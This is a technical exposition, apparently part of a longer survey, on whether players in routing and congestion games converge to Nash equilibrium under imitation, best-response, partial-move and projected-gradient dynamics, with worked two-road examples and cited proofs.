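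When users differ in size, the fast convergence can disappear. Even-Dar and Mansour construct a case with two links in which every such indifference rule needs on the order of √n rounds with high probability. The users fall into √n weight classes, and each class so outweighs the lighter ones that the classes can only balance one after another, starting with the heaviest. The example rules out a general theorem of fast convergence for users of different sizes. But with 16 users, the heaviest would weigh about 17 million times as much as the lightest, so we can infer little from it about a road with cars and lorries.

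Berenbrink and colleagues study a protocol that requires less information. Each player looks at one randomly chosen road. If its load X' is at least two lower than the load X on the player's own road, the player moves there with probability 1 − X'/X. Players don't need to know the average load or the number of players. With two roads, a player looks at the other road half the time, so the overall probability of moving is (1/2)(1 − X'/X), which equals d/(2L). The protocol is therefore the same as BALANCE on two roads and differs from it only when there are more.

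With m roads and n players, the protocol reaches an equilibrium in an expected time on the order of log log n + m⁴. If there are fewer roads than the cube root of n, all the loads come within any given percentage of one another in about log log n rounds. The final correction is slow. Suppose 200 players use 100 roads, and every road has two players except for one with three and one with a single player. Only the three players on the fullest road can improve, and each has a 1% chance per round of looking at the right road and then moves with probability two thirds. Correcting this one misplaced player therefore takes about 50 rounds. Berenbrink and colleagues prove that the time must grow at least in proportion to m, so the true growth lies between m and m⁴.

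The condition that the difference be at least two matters a great deal. Without it, a player may move to a road with exactly one player fewer, which saves nothing if nobody else moves. Suppose there are n players and n roads, so that at equilibrium each player has a road alone. Near that state, most players are already alone, and any of them who looks at an empty road moves there and leaves another road empty. Sometimes two players move to the same empty road. Berenbrink and colleagues prove that these moves keep at least about √n roads empty for a time exponential in √n.

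### Imitation on general networks

Ackermann and colleagues go beyond parallel links to networks in which all players share an origin and a destination, with any delay functions that never fall as load rises. Each player picks another player at random and works out what the delay on that player's route would be if they switched to it and nobody else moved. If the saving exceeds a threshold ν, the player copies the route with probability λ/d times the saving as a fraction of the current delay. λ is a small constant, and d is now a bound on the elasticity of the delay functions, not the difference in loads. An elasticity of 4 means that a 1% rise in load increases the delay by about 4%.

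Dividing by d prevents overshooting. Suppose one road always takes c minutes and another takes x^d minutes at load x, currently a little less than c. Without the division, so many players would copy the users of the faster road that its delay would rise by about d times the difference between the two delays. With the division and a small enough λ, the error terms cancel at most half of the savings that the movers expect, so Φ falls on average in every round until no player can save more than ν by copying another player.

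Approximate convergence is fast. Ackermann and colleagues call a state approximately stable if all but a fraction δ of the players have a delay within a fraction ε of the average, give or take ν. The expected time to reach such a state is on the order of d/(ε²δ) times the logarithm of the ratio of Φ's starting value to its minimum. With polynomial delay functions, this grows only with the logarithm of the number of players. It doesn't depend on the number of possible routes, even though exact equilibria can be PLS-complete to find. However, the state can drift out of approximate stability again, and the bound omits a large constant. One case in the proof needs λ to be below about 1/6,000. At that value, even with an elasticity of 1, a driver who could halve their delay by copying the route they have just looked at would do so less than once in 12,000 rounds. The theorem describes how the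 time grows, and the actual times might be much shorter with a larger λ, but the proof doesn't cover larger values.

Imitation can stop in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium. In the two-road game ν is 1, so play stops at six and four, where each player on the busier road could still reduce their delay by exactly 1 by switching. It also stops at ten and zero, the worst state, because nobody is on the empty road to copy. Ackermann and colleagues show that if players start at random on a fixed set of parallel roads, each with zero delay when empty, the chance that a road loses all its users within any polynomial number of rounds is exponentially small in the number of players.

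An exploration rule guarantees that players reach an exact Nash equilibrium. Under this rule, players look at random routes instead of random players and move with an even smaller probability. The time to reach equilibrium is pseudo-polynomial and can be very long when the smallest possible saving is tiny. If each player chooses between imitation and exploration with equal probability in each round, the group gets close to equilibrium in at most about twice the time imitation alone takes, and eventually reaches an exact one.

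### Arbitrary schedules and delayed information

All these results assume that each player's timing is independent of the others'. In practice it may not be, for example if phones on the same network receive traffic updates together. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (Jaggard, Schapira and Wright, 2009) allows any schedule, with any group of players moving in each round, as long as every player gets infinitely many turns. In a potential game, this condition guarantees convergence if players move one at a time, but play may not converge if they move in groups, even groups of two.

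The ten players form five pairs, A to E. The members of each pair always revise together, and the pairs take turns in alphabetical order. Pairs A, C and E start on the first road.

| Turn | Pairs on the first road | Pairs on the second road | Loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | A, C, E | B, D | 6 and 4 |
| A | C, E | A, B, D | 4 and 6 |
| B | B, C, E | A, D | 6 and 4 |
| C | B, E | A, C, D | 4 and 6 |
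| D | B, D, E | A, C | 6 and 4 |
| E | B, D | A, C, E | 4 and 6 |

Whenever a pair's turn comes, both members are on the busier road, and each expects to save 1 by switching. After five turns the state is the mirror image of the starting state, so the pattern repeats forever. Φ stays at 31 throughout, and every player gets a turn every five rounds.

Jaggard and colleagues prove that best responses can fail to converge in any game with two or more pure equilibria, if players always break ties in the same way. For some starting state and some schedule that gives everyone infinitely many turns, players keep switching forever. This covers the two-road game, which has 252 equilibria. The proof adapts a technique that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson used to show that computers can't be certain of reaching agreement if one of them might fail. The result applies to any rule in which players react only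 to the recent choices of others. It doesn't cover inertia, because a player who sometimes stays put is also reacting to their own current route.

The result has practical relevance for firms sending data. Sami, Schapira and Zohar had already proved a version for the protocol that the Internet's component networks use to choose routes to one another. They showed that if two different stable sets of routes exist, the choices can oscillate indefinitely. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*, list congestion control among the other applications. These worst-case results show that a bad schedule exists, but not that one is likely.

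A random schedule removes the problem in potential games, by the argument about single movers, but not in every game. Jaggard and colleagues give an example with n players, three options per player and two stable states. Only 4n + 2 of its 3ⁿ starting states can lead to a stable one, which is 42 out of 59,049 with ten players.

Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues, in *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, add delays in information. Each player who changes route sends a message to every other player, the messages can take any length of time to arrive, and players respond to the latest news they have. Even with eleven players, they prove, it is undecidable whether best responses always settle whatever the delays, so no program can answer this question correctly for every game. The number of messages in transit has no limit, so a queue of undelivered messages can act as a computer's memory. The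 proof builds games in which the players' best responses carry out a program step by step, and play is certain to settle only if the program halts from every possible starting configuration.

If players see one another's choices immediately and only the schedule is arbitrary, a program can go through all the states of a game with a fixed number of players to check whether they settle. When the number of players can grow, this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Checking whether players who revise at random times settle with probability one is also PSPACE-complete.

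The undecidability result covers games in general, and particular games can be easy to check. When every player has two options and never faces a tie, Engelberg and colleagues prove that best responses settle under all information delays if and only if the game is dominance-solvable. A game is dominance-solvable if repeatedly crossing out options that are never a best response leaves each player with only one. If the second road always had a delay of 11, nobody would ever want to use it, and all ten players would end up on the first road however late their information was. With two identical roads, each road is sometimes the best response, so nothing can be crossed out and some pattern of information delays keeps the players switching forever. Engelberg and colleagues leave open whether checking for convergence becomes tractable when the game is known to have a potential.

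## Proofs for players who split their traffic and best-respond exactly

A player who can split traffic can move any amount of it, rather than a whole unit or nothing. This removes one source of overshooting, but players who update simultaneously may still overshoot because they all correct for the same imbalance.

### Simultaneous best responses on two roads

Suppose n players each divide one unit between two roads whose delay equals their load. At equilibrium everyone sends half a unit down each road. Let d_i be the amount by which player i's traffic on the first road exceeds one half, so d_i lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and let D be the sum of all the d_i. The roads carry n/2 + D and n/2 − D, and player i's cost works out as n/2 + 2·d_i·D. If S_i is the sum of the other players' deviations, then D = d_i + S_i and the cost is

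n/2 + 2d_i² + 2d_i·S_i.

This is lowest at d_i = −S_i/2, where the player offsets half of the others' combined deviation, or at the nearer end of the feasible range if −S_i/2 falls outside it.

If all n players have the same deviation d and revise together, each player's deviation becomes −(n − 1)d/2. The deviation therefore changes sign each round, and its size is multiplied by (n − 1)/2. With two players, this factor is 1/2 and the deviation shrinks toward zero. With three, it is 1, so the players alternate forever between deviations of d and −d. With four or more, it exceeds 1, and the deviations grow until they reach the limits of feasibility.

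With ten players the factor is 4.5. Suppose each player starts with 0.51 of a unit on the first road, 0.01 more than at equilibrium. Over the next three rounds, each player puts 0.455, then about 0.70, then 0 on that road. All ten are then sending everything down the second road, which is the worst possible outcome, and they all switch roads in every later round.

The gap between two players' deviations halves in the next round, and it shrinks at least as fast when the limits cut a response short. Ten players who start with five whole units on each road therefore converge under simultaneous updating. The loads stay at five and five, and a player who began with a whole unit on the first road keeps 0.75 of it there after one round, then 0.625, then 0.5625. But with four or more players, any inequality in the loads eventually leads to the two-cycle, because the players' splits become almost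 identical while their shared deviation keeps growing.

Nadav works through the same game for n ≥ 3 players who all start on one road. Each player's best response is to send all their traffic down the empty road, so the group moves back and forth forever at an average cost of n, twice the equilibrium cost. As in the unsplittable two-cycle, the average flow over time is the equilibrium flow. A player who had kept their traffic evenly split while the others alternated would have had a cost of n/2.

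Nadav also proves that this gap between average flow and average cost can't persist if players avoid regret. A procedure has no external regret if the player's average cost ends up no higher than the best single fixed split would have given. If delays are affine (a constant plus a multiple of the load) and every player uses such a procedure, average flows and average costs both converge to their equilibrium values. The players' splits may still keep changing. In Nadav's example, Alice and Bob each have one unit, take opposite roads and swap every day. Each has the equilibrium cost of 1 a day, while any fixed split would have cost at least 1.25. Nadav constructs the two procedures specifically to produce this pattern, and exact best responders would leave it at once and converge.

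The same factor appears in Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With a straight-line demand curve and constant unit costs, a firm's best output falls by half a unit for each extra unit its rivals produce. Nadav recounts Cournot's result that two firms that respond simultaneously reach equilibrium, and Theocharis's result that four or more do not.

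### Other roads and steeper delays

The factor −(n − 1)/2 holds for any two roads with affine delays, not only identical ones, because a player who uses both roads still offsets half of the traffic the others shift. Different slopes, constants and demands move the equilibrium but don't change the dynamics around it.

*Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs* (Altman, Başar and colleagues, 2002) gives an explicit formula for the equilibrium on parallel links with affine delays. If the second road in the ten-player game has an extra constant delay of 1.1, each player sends 0.55 units down the first road at equilibrium, and the marginal cost is 6.05 on both roads. If all players deviate from 0.55 by the same small amount, the deviation still grows by a factor of 4.5 each round.

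Convex delays, which rise faster as load increases, make matters worse. If c' and c'' are the first and second derivatives of a road's delay at its current load, and x is the player's own traffic there, the player's offset on two identical, equally loaded roads is

θ = (c' + x·c'') / (2c' + x·c'')

for each unit the others shift. This is 1/2 for affine delays and lies between 1/2 and 1 for convex ones. With three players and delays equal to the square of the load, it is 4/7 at equilibrium, so a shared deviation grows by a factor of 8/7 each round instead of staying the same size. For two players the factor remains below 1 however steep the delays are. On any two roads with convex delays, simultaneous best responses are unstable near an equilibrium at which four or more players use both roads.

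### One player at a time

The same ten players converge if they take turns. Consider the function

Ψ = D² + d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n².

When player i changes d_i and nobody else moves, Ψ changes by exactly as much as player i's cost does, so Ψ is a potential function for this game. It is a convex quadratic whose only minimum is where every d_i is zero. A best response minimises Ψ along one coordinate, and if the player moves by m, Ψ falls by at least 2m².

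Because Ψ can't fall below zero, the moves must shrink towards zero. In the limit every player is best-responding, which is true only at the equilibrium. For every n, this proves convergence when players move in a fixed order, and convergence with probability one when they move in random order.

Suppose all ten players start with all their traffic on the first road and take turns in a fixed order. The first four move everything to the second road. The fifth leaves 0.25 of its traffic on the first road, the sixth 0.625 and the seventh 0.8125, and the last three leave between 0.9 and 0.98. The loads are then about 4.5 and 5.5, and Ψ has fallen from 27.5 to 2.0. After a second round, Ψ is still about 1.1. The players balance the roads quickly but take much longer to even out their individual splits.

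The reason is that once a player makes a best response that no limit constrains, D equals the negative of that player's deviation. The next player's best response is then the midpoint between their old split and the split the previous player just chose. In the example, the sixth player had 1 on the first road and the fifth had just chosen 0.25, so the sixth chose 0.625.

In a fixed order, every player always averages with the same predecessor. A pattern in which the splits vary gradually around the cycle, with some players leaning towards each road, disappears slowly because neighbours in the order already have similar splits. For large n, the slowest such pattern shrinks by a fraction of about 40/n² per round of n turns. With ten players, the exact figure is about 22% per round. With 100 players, it is less than 0.4%, so halving the pattern takes about 180 rounds, or 18,000 turns.

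Random order avoids this because the previous mover can be anyone. From any state, a turn by one randomly chosen player reduces Ψ on average by at least a fraction 1/(2n). With 100 players, about 280 turns reduce the average value of Ψ to at most a quarter of its starting value, which corresponds to halving the deviations. A fixed order was faster for whole-unit players on these two roads, but random order is much faster for large groups of players who split their traffic.

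### Moving part of the way

Players who revise together can also converge if each moves only a small enough fraction α of the way from their current split to their best response. Each round then multiplies any deviation from equilibrium that all players share by 1 − α(n + 1)/2, and any difference between two players by 1 − α/2. The first factor lies between −1 and 1 exactly when α is below 4/(n + 1). For ten players the threshold is 4/11, or about 0.36, so moving halfway each round is too much.

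Below the threshold, the players converge from any starting point, including points where the limits cut best responses short. If m_i is the full move to player i's best response, a round of partial moves lowers Ψ by at least α[4 − α(n + 1)] times the sum of the m_i². The factor α[4 − α(n + 1)] is positive whenever α is below 4/(n + 1). In this game a full best response equals a projected gradient step with a step size of 1/2, so the same bound limits the size of gradient steps.

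A smaller fraction isn't always slower. With α = 2/(n + 1), the shared deviation vanishes in one round if no limit interferes, and only the differences between players remain. If ten players all start on the first road and use α = 2/11, the limits bind for three rounds, and everyone reaches an exact half-and-half split in the fourth. If the ten players start with different splits, the differences shrink by only one eleventh per round. Convergence from the worst starting point is fastest with α = 4/(n + 2). For ten players this is 1/3, and both kinds of deviation shrink by a sixth per round.

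To use the rule, players need little more than an estimate of n, the number of players. Overestimating n is safe, but underestimating it could make play diverge. For example, ten players who think there are only five would accept any fraction below 2/3.

### Independent random updating

Players might instead make a full best response with probability p and otherwise keep their current split. On average, each round then multiplies the total deviation D by 1 − p(n + 1)/2, the damping factor with p in place of α. This does not prove that every p below 4/(n + 1) leads to equilibrium, because the average leaves out the random variation around it.

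Suppose each of ten players puts 0.6 units of traffic on the first road and 0.4 on the second, giving loads of 6 and 4. With p = 2/11 the average factor is zero, and the expected loads after one round are 5 and 5. Each player who revises moves 0.55 units from the first road to the second, so the actual loads depend on how many players revise.

| Players who revise | Chance | Load on the first road |
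|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 6.00 |
| 1 | 30% | 5.45 |
| 2 | 30% | 4.90 |
| 3 | 18% | 4.35 |
| 4 or more | 9% | 3.80 or less |

None of these outcomes is a balanced load, and in the last row the roads are further from balance than before.

The potential gives a firmer guarantee. With m_i again standing for player i's full move, the expected change in Ψ is at most

−p(2 + p)·Σm_i² + p²·(Σm_i)².

The second term is the harm from several players moving together. It is largest relative to the first when all the moves are equal, and even then the total is negative if p is below 2/(n − 1). Below this value, Ψ falls on average in every round, and the players converge with probability one from any starting point. With three players, any p below 1 is enough, so any positive chance of staying put in each round keeps them from alternating forever.

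A larger p may also work. As long as no limit binds, the averages of D² and Σd_i² can be calculated exactly from one round to the next, and both shrink to zero when p is below a third threshold, 8/(3n − 1).

| Players | Ψ falls on average every round | Average squared deviation shrinks | Average deviation shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | p < 0.67 | p < 0.73 | p < 0.80 |
| 10 | p < 0.22 | p < 0.28 | p < 0.36 |
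| 100 | p < 0.020 | p < 0.027 | p < 0.040 |

Between the last two thresholds, the average deviation tends to zero because overshoots in opposite directions cancel, but the average squared deviation grows until the limits stop it. This growth doesn't prove that an individual run fails to settle, because a few very large overshoots can dominate an average of squares.

The proof that inertia always leads to equilibrium in the unsplittable game doesn't extend to players who split their traffic. It relies on there being finitely many states and an equilibrium that players never leave. Players who split their traffic only get close to the equilibrium, and a later round in which many of them move can push them away again.

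### Two players on more general networks

Orda and colleagues proved the first convergence result for this kind of game in 1993, for two users who alternate exact best responses on two links. They assume that each user measures the loads, calculates and adjusts instantly, so moves never overlap. The proof requires only that each user's marginal cost on a link rises with both the user's own traffic and the total traffic there. If one user sends more traffic down the first link, the other's best response is to send the same amount or less down that link.

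When one player raises its flow on a link, the other responds by lowering its own, which leads the first to raise its flow again. Each player's flow on a link therefore moves in only one direction from turn to turn. In the two-road game with player 2 starting entirely on the first road, player 1's successive amounts there are 0.25, 0.4375 and 0.484, while player 2's are 0.625, 0.531 and 0.508. Because the flows also stay within fixed bounds, they must converge, and by continuity their limits are best responses to each other.

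The observation no longer helps when there is a third user, because each user reacts to two others who may have moved in opposite directions. Orda and colleagues describe the result as "not readily extendible" to more general cases.

The result also covers two players who update simultaneously. Player 1's split in round 3 responds to player 2's in round 2, which responded to player 1's in round 1. The simultaneous process therefore consists of two separate alternating sequences, each of which converges. The same argument extends every convergence theorem for two alternating players to simultaneous updates.

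Mertzios, in *Fast Convergence of Routing Games with Splittable Flows*, extends convergence to two players on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The players may have different demands and different delay functions. The proof tracks how much traffic changes route at each step. If one player adds traffic to a link and the other responds by removing some, the second player removes less than the first added. Removing the same amount would restore the link's old total load but leave the second player with less of their own traffic there, so their marginal cost would be lower than before and they would have removed too much. Each step therefore moves less traffic than the one before.

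Mertzios shows that each step moves at most 1 − λ times as much traffic as the step before, where λ is the smallest slope of any delay function divided by the fastest rate at which a player's marginal cost can rise with the player's own traffic. On a network with m links, a step moves at most ε units of traffic after about log(m/ε) / log(1/(1 − λ)) steps. With affine delays λ is 1/2, so on two roads 13 steps are enough to bring the movement below a thousandth of a unit when neither player's demand exceeds one.

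The guarantee weakens quickly on roads with curved delay functions. If the delay is x + x² and each player has one unit, λ is only 1/12. The standard road-traffic formula is a constant plus a multiple of a power of the load, usually the fourth, so its slope on an empty road is zero. Then λ is also zero and the bound gives no convergence rate, although the theorem is stated for increasing and convex delay functions, which appears to include this formula.

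Altman's early local convergence results for two links with linear costs hold for any number of users. Another early paper, Altman, Pourtallier and Boulogne (2002), proves that three algorithms based on best replies converge to the equilibrium in a distributed computing problem with linear costs. For two processors, the proof uses the one-directional movement of successive updates, as Orda and colleagues did.

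### Potentials for more than two players

For affine delays, players who take turns converge on any network, however many of them there are. If the delay on link e is a_e·x_e + b_e with a_e above zero, the function

Σ_e [ (a_e/2)·(x_e² + Σ_i x_ie²) + b_e·x_e ]

is a potential, and up to a constant it equals Ψ on the two identical roads. Harks credits Cominetti and co-workers with the existence of a convex potential for affine delays. Each best response minimises the function over one player's possible splits, so the earlier argument for Ψ carries over, and the players' demands, origins and destinations may differ. Altman, Başar and colleagues use the associated matrix of second derivatives, with 2a_e on the diagonal and a_e elsewhere, to prove that the affine equilibrium is unique.

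Games with quadratic or higher-degree delays generally have no potential, as Harks notes. When player j sends more traffic down a link, player i's marginal cost there rises at the rate c' + x_i·c'', and when player i sends more, player j's rises at the rate c' + x_j·c''. A potential exists only if these two rates are always equal. They are equal when c'' is zero, but otherwise only in states where the two players send the same amount down the link.

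Some of the literature suggests that players with identical demands are an exception. Mertzios states that a game among such players has an exact potential. Brun, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) state the same in *The Joint Spectral Radius Approach to the Convergence of Best Response Dynamics* and give a formula for the potential that depends only on the total loads. In the two-road game with ten players, the potential is 5.5 times the sum of the squared loads, which is smallest when each road has a load of five.

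The formula's minimum is at the equilibrium loads of identical players, but the formula isn't a potential. If five players have a whole unit on each road and one of them moves a quarter of a unit to the other road, that player's cost falls by 0.125, while the value of the formula rises by about 0.69. The formula therefore can't be used to show that best responses lead to the equilibrium, and convergence for identical players with curved delays needs another proof.

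On two links there is one, for any number of players and any increasing convex delays. It uses a construction that game theorists apply to games in which each player reacts only to the sum of the others' choices. On two links, the sum S of the others' traffic on the first link determines a player's best response b_i(S), because the rest of their traffic must be on the second. This response falls as S rises, by less than one unit for each unit of S, so each of the player's possible responses x corresponds to one value of S, written b_i⁻¹(x). Now take the function

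P = Σ_{i<j} x_i·x_j − Σ_i ∫ b_i⁻¹(x_i) dx_i,

where x_i is player i's traffic on the first link. If only x_i changes, the slope of P is S − b_i⁻¹(x_i). It is negative below the best response, zero at the best response and positive above it. Every exact best response therefore minimises P along the player's own coordinate.

P is strictly convex and, as with Ψ, each move lowers it by at least a fixed multiple of the square of the move's size. Players therefore converge to the unique equilibrium if they take turns in a fixed order, and do so with probability one if they move in random order. This holds even if the demands and delay functions differ. But the players must best-respond exactly, because a player's cost and P don't change by the same amount, and a move that lowers the player's cost but undershoots or overshoots the best response can raise P.

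With three or more links, a player reacts to how the others spread their traffic, which a single number cannot describe. In general, no function like P exists in this case, so a proof needs a different approach.

### The joint spectral radius method

A potential function was available only for special cases such as two players, so Seregina used a different method in *Applications of game theory to distributed routing and delay tolerant networking*. *On the convergence of the best-response algorithm in routing games* (Brun, Prabhu and Seregina, 2014) develops that method for parallel links and players who take turns in a fixed order.

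The method compares two runs of the same process from slightly different starting points. If the distance between them always shrinks to zero, every run must approach the equilibrium, because a run that starts at the equilibrium stays there. One round of turns approximately multiplies a small difference between the runs by the Jacobian matrix of the round. With curved delays, this matrix varies from state to state, so the difference after many rounds depends on a long product of different matrices.

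Differences can grow when matrices are mixed, even if each matrix on its own makes them shrink in the long run. For example, if A maps (x, y) to (2y, 0) and B maps (x, y) to (0, 2x), applying either matrix twice gives zero. But applying B and then A multiplies the first coordinate by four, so repeating that pair makes any nonzero difference in the first coordinate grow without limit.

The joint spectral radius of a set of matrices is the highest long-run growth rate per matrix that any sequence drawn from the set can produce. For A and B it is 2. If the joint spectral radius of all the one-round Jacobians is below 1, products of them shrink to zero as they get longer, and the players converge from any starting point.

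Brun and colleagues find that the matrices have a simple structure. When the others add a small amount h_e of traffic to each link e, the player withdraws a fraction θ_e of that amount from link e, then spreads everything withdrawn over the links in use. If the others take traffic off a link, h_e is negative and the player adds traffic there instead. θ_e is the offset given earlier, so it lies between 1/2 and some number q below 1.

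With two players, each turn contributes one such matrix to a single product. The 2022 proof shows that each further matrix multiplies a measure of the product's spread by at most that matrix's largest θ_e. Since θ_e never exceeds q, the joint spectral radius of these matrices is at most q. For the delay x + x² with two one-unit players, q is 0.625, while Mertzios's proof guarantees a factor of 11/12 per step. For delays that are a constant plus a multiple of the fourth power of load, θ_e never exceeds 4/5, so this method gives a rate where Mertzios's bound gives none. But it covers only parallel links, while Mertzios's theorem includes all series-parallel networks.

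With three players, the products become sums, because the third player reacts to the first player's change, to the second player's change, and to the part of the second player's change that was a reaction to the first. These terms can reinforce or cancel each other, and a bound that adds up their sizes does not account for any cancellation. In the two-road game with affine delays, the matrix is the same in every state, so its growth rate can be calculated directly. The rate per round is about 0.35 for three players, 0.78 for ten and 0.996 for 100.

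Brun, Prabhu and Seregina prove that the joint spectral radius is below 1 for two players on any number of parallel links, for a wide class of delay functions, and for any number of players and links when delays are linear. They conjecture that the same holds for any number of players and links under reasonable convexity assumptions. Their numerical experiments support the conjecture, but in 2022 they still listed its proof as future work, along with the case of two links and many players.

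Convergence on two links follows from the function P. The full conjecture still appears to be open. Harks's July 2026 account of earlier work includes Mertzios's two-player theorem but no convergence theorem for three or more players who take turns making exact best responses under general convex delays. The unresolved case therefore has at least three players, at least three links and curved delays.

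A proof of the conjecture would settle whether the players converge, but it couldn't guarantee a useful speed for large groups. Even in the two-road game with affine delays, the growth rate per round approaches 1 as players join, because a fixed order allows slow patterns. Any bound that covers every number of players must therefore approach 1 too. The conjecture also covers only players who take turns in a fixed order, and simultaneous best responses would still be unstable with four or more players.

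## Projected gradient steps: what the projection does and what convergence needs

To compute an exact best response, a player must know how each road's delay depends on its traffic and solve a small optimisation problem. A projected gradient step needs only the current marginal costs, but someone has to choose a step size, and most of the theory is about how small it must be.

### The step and the projection

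Let x_i be player i's current split, g_i(x) the list of marginal costs on player i's routes when the whole state is x, and Π_i the projection, which returns a point to the nearest feasible split. With step size α, the update is

x_i → Π_i[x_i − α·g_i(x)].

To find the nearest feasible split, the player adds the same amount to every route and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the total equals the demand. Suppose a player with one unit has three routes, and subtracting the gradient leaves 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. Adding 0.15 to each gives 0.65, 0.35 and −0.25, and setting the last to zero gives a total of 1. Because the player adds the same amount to every route, only differences between marginal costs affect the result, and an equal toll on all routes would not change it.

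The projection has two useful properties. The first is that it never increases the distance to a feasible point. Let q be the point before projection, p its projection and z any feasible split. Then (q − p)·(z − p) can't be positive, because if it were, a small move from p towards z would be feasible and would end up closer to q. Expanding the square gives

|q − z|² = |q − p|² + |p − z|² + 2(q − p)·(p − z),

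and the last term is at least zero, so p is at least as close to z as q was. The same inequality, applied twice, shows that the projections of two points are never farther apart than the points themselves. Since an equilibrium is feasible, the projection can't push a player away from it.

This compares the projected point with q, not with the player's split before the step. If the gradient part of the step takes the player far past the equilibrium, the projection may correct only part of the overshoot.

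The second property is that the fixed points of the update are exactly the Nash equilibria, provided each player's cost is convex in that player's own traffic. A player stays put when x_i is the projection of x_i − α·g_i(x). By the inequality above, this happens exactly when g_i(x)·(z − x_i) is at least zero for every feasible split z. Because a convex function lies above its tangent, no feasible split then lowers the player's cost, so the player is best-responding. Conversely, if a player is best-responding, no small shift of traffic lowers their cost, so the inequality holds and the player stays put. The inequality doesn't involve α, so every positive step size gives the same fixed points.

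Without convexity, a player could stop at a split that is better only than nearby splits, or even at a local maximum of its cost, where the gradient is also zero.

Stacking all the players' gradients into one list F(x) turns the equilibrium condition into a variational inequality: F(x)·(z − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible state z. Gentile, Parise and colleagues (2017) point out in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* that when the players share a limit, such as a cap on the traffic a road may carry, every solution of the inequality is still an equilibrium, but some equilibria don't solve it.

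### Ten players on two roads

In the splittable two-road game with n players, d_i is again player i's deviation from an even split, and D is the sum of the d_i. The marginal costs on the two roads differ by 2(D + d_i), and the projection divides this difference equally between the roads, so a simultaneous step changes d_i to

d_i − α(D + d_i),

or to the nearer of −1/2 and 1/2 if the result is outside that range. Until a limit binds, this is the same as moving a fraction 2α of the way to the best response. The factors from the previous section therefore become 1 − α(n + 1) for a deviation that all players share and 1 − α for differences between players.

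| Step size | Factor for a shared deviation | Factor for differences between players | Result from unequal loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 | converges |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | converges |
| 1/6 | −0.83 | 0.83 | converges |
| 2/11 | −1 | 0.82 | a shared deviation alternates forever |
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | two-cycle between the roads |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | two-cycle between the roads |

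The last row is the exact best response. The limit of 4/(n + 1) on partial moves becomes a limit of 2/(n + 1) on the step size, or about 0.18 for ten players.

Suppose the step size is 0.2 and each player starts with 0.51 of a unit on the first road. The deviation from an even split grows by a fifth every round and changes sign each time, and after 22 rounds all ten players have everything on the same road. Without the projection, the deviation would keep growing and the players would soon be sending negative amounts of traffic. A player who has a whole unit on the first road steps to −0.1 there and 1.1 on the second road, and the projection brings this back to 0 and 1. The step leaves the player 0.6 away from an even split, and the projection reduces this to 0.5, the same distance as before the step. The same thing happens in the other direction in the next round, so the projection turns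 divergence into a two-cycle in which everyone has a delay of 10.

### A convex potential and a small step

One sufficient condition for convergence is that all players are descending the same convex function. When delays rise linearly with load, that function is the convex potential from the previous section, here called U. Each player's marginal cost is the slope of U in that player's own traffic, so the players' gradients together form the gradient of U. Projecting each player's split separately gives the same result as projecting the whole state at once, because no player's feasible splits depend on anyone else's. A simultaneous round is therefore one projected gradient step on U.

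Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, meaning that the gradient never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If a round takes the state from x to x', then

U(x') ≤ U(x) − (1/α − L/2)·|x' − x|².

The 1/α comes from the projection inequality with z = x, which shows that the move lowers U by at least |x' − x|²/α to first order. The L/2 comes from curvature, which can reduce this decrease by at most (L/2)|x' − x|². If α is below 2/L, every round lowers U unless nobody moves. Since U has a minimum, the moves must shrink to zero, and the state approaches a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

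For parallel roads, L is (n + 1) times the steepest slope of any road's delay. This gives 2/(n + 1) again in the two-road game, so the general condition is exact there. When players choose among routes with several links, L can be larger, because one shift of traffic changes the load on many links. Multiplying the parallel-road value by the number of links on the longest route, and by the largest number of one player's routes that share a link, gives an upper bound on L.

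The inequality also holds when only some of the players take a step, and U then falls by (1/α − L/2) times the sum of the squares of their moves. With a small enough step, the players therefore converge under any schedule that gives everyone a turn within some fixed number of rounds, however the turns overlap. The schedule of five pairs keeps ten whole-unit players switching forever, but players who split their traffic converge under it if their steps are below 2/11.

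Tsitsiklis and Bertsekas (1986) proved a result of this kind for data networks. In their model, the nodes where traffic enters the network divide it among paths to minimise the total cost across all links, rather than each user's own cost. Each node takes projected gradient steps at times of its own choosing, using delayed measurements averaged over a period. The traffic also takes time to follow a new routing decision. The routing still converges to the optimum if the step is small enough and the delays and the gaps between updates are bounded. The more slowly the traffic follows, the smaller the step has to be. Tsitsiklis and Bertsekas trace gradient projection in data routing back to Gallager.

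Their setting has a single function to descend because the designer chose one. As the previous section showed, selfish players who count their own effect on the roads generally have no such function when delays are curved. Gentile and colleagues note that players who ignore their own effect still have one. In the two-road game, these players change d_i to d_i − αD, so the loads balance if α is below 2/n, but the differences between the players' individual splits stay the same.

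### Strong monotonicity

A second sufficient condition does not require a potential. A game is monotone if (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is at least zero for all states x and y, and strongly monotone with constant μ if this product is at least μ·|x − y|². Roughly, when the state moves, the gradients change in a way that, on balance, pushes it back.

Suppose F is strongly monotone and has Lipschitz constant L, and let x* be the equilibrium. Since x* is a fixed point, it equals the projection of x* − αF(x*). The projection can't increase the distance between two points, so after one simultaneous round,

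|x' − x*|² ≤ |x − x*|² − 2α(F(x) − F(x*))·(x − x*) + α²·|F(x) − F(x*)|² ≤ (1 − 2αμ + α²L²)·|x − x*|².

The factor on the right is below 1 exactly when α is below 2μ/L². The distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per round, from any starting point. This standard calculation appears in many fields, for example in *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information* (2025). The bound is lowest at α = μ/L², the step size that *Geometric Convergence of Gradient Play Algorithms for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2018) recommends.

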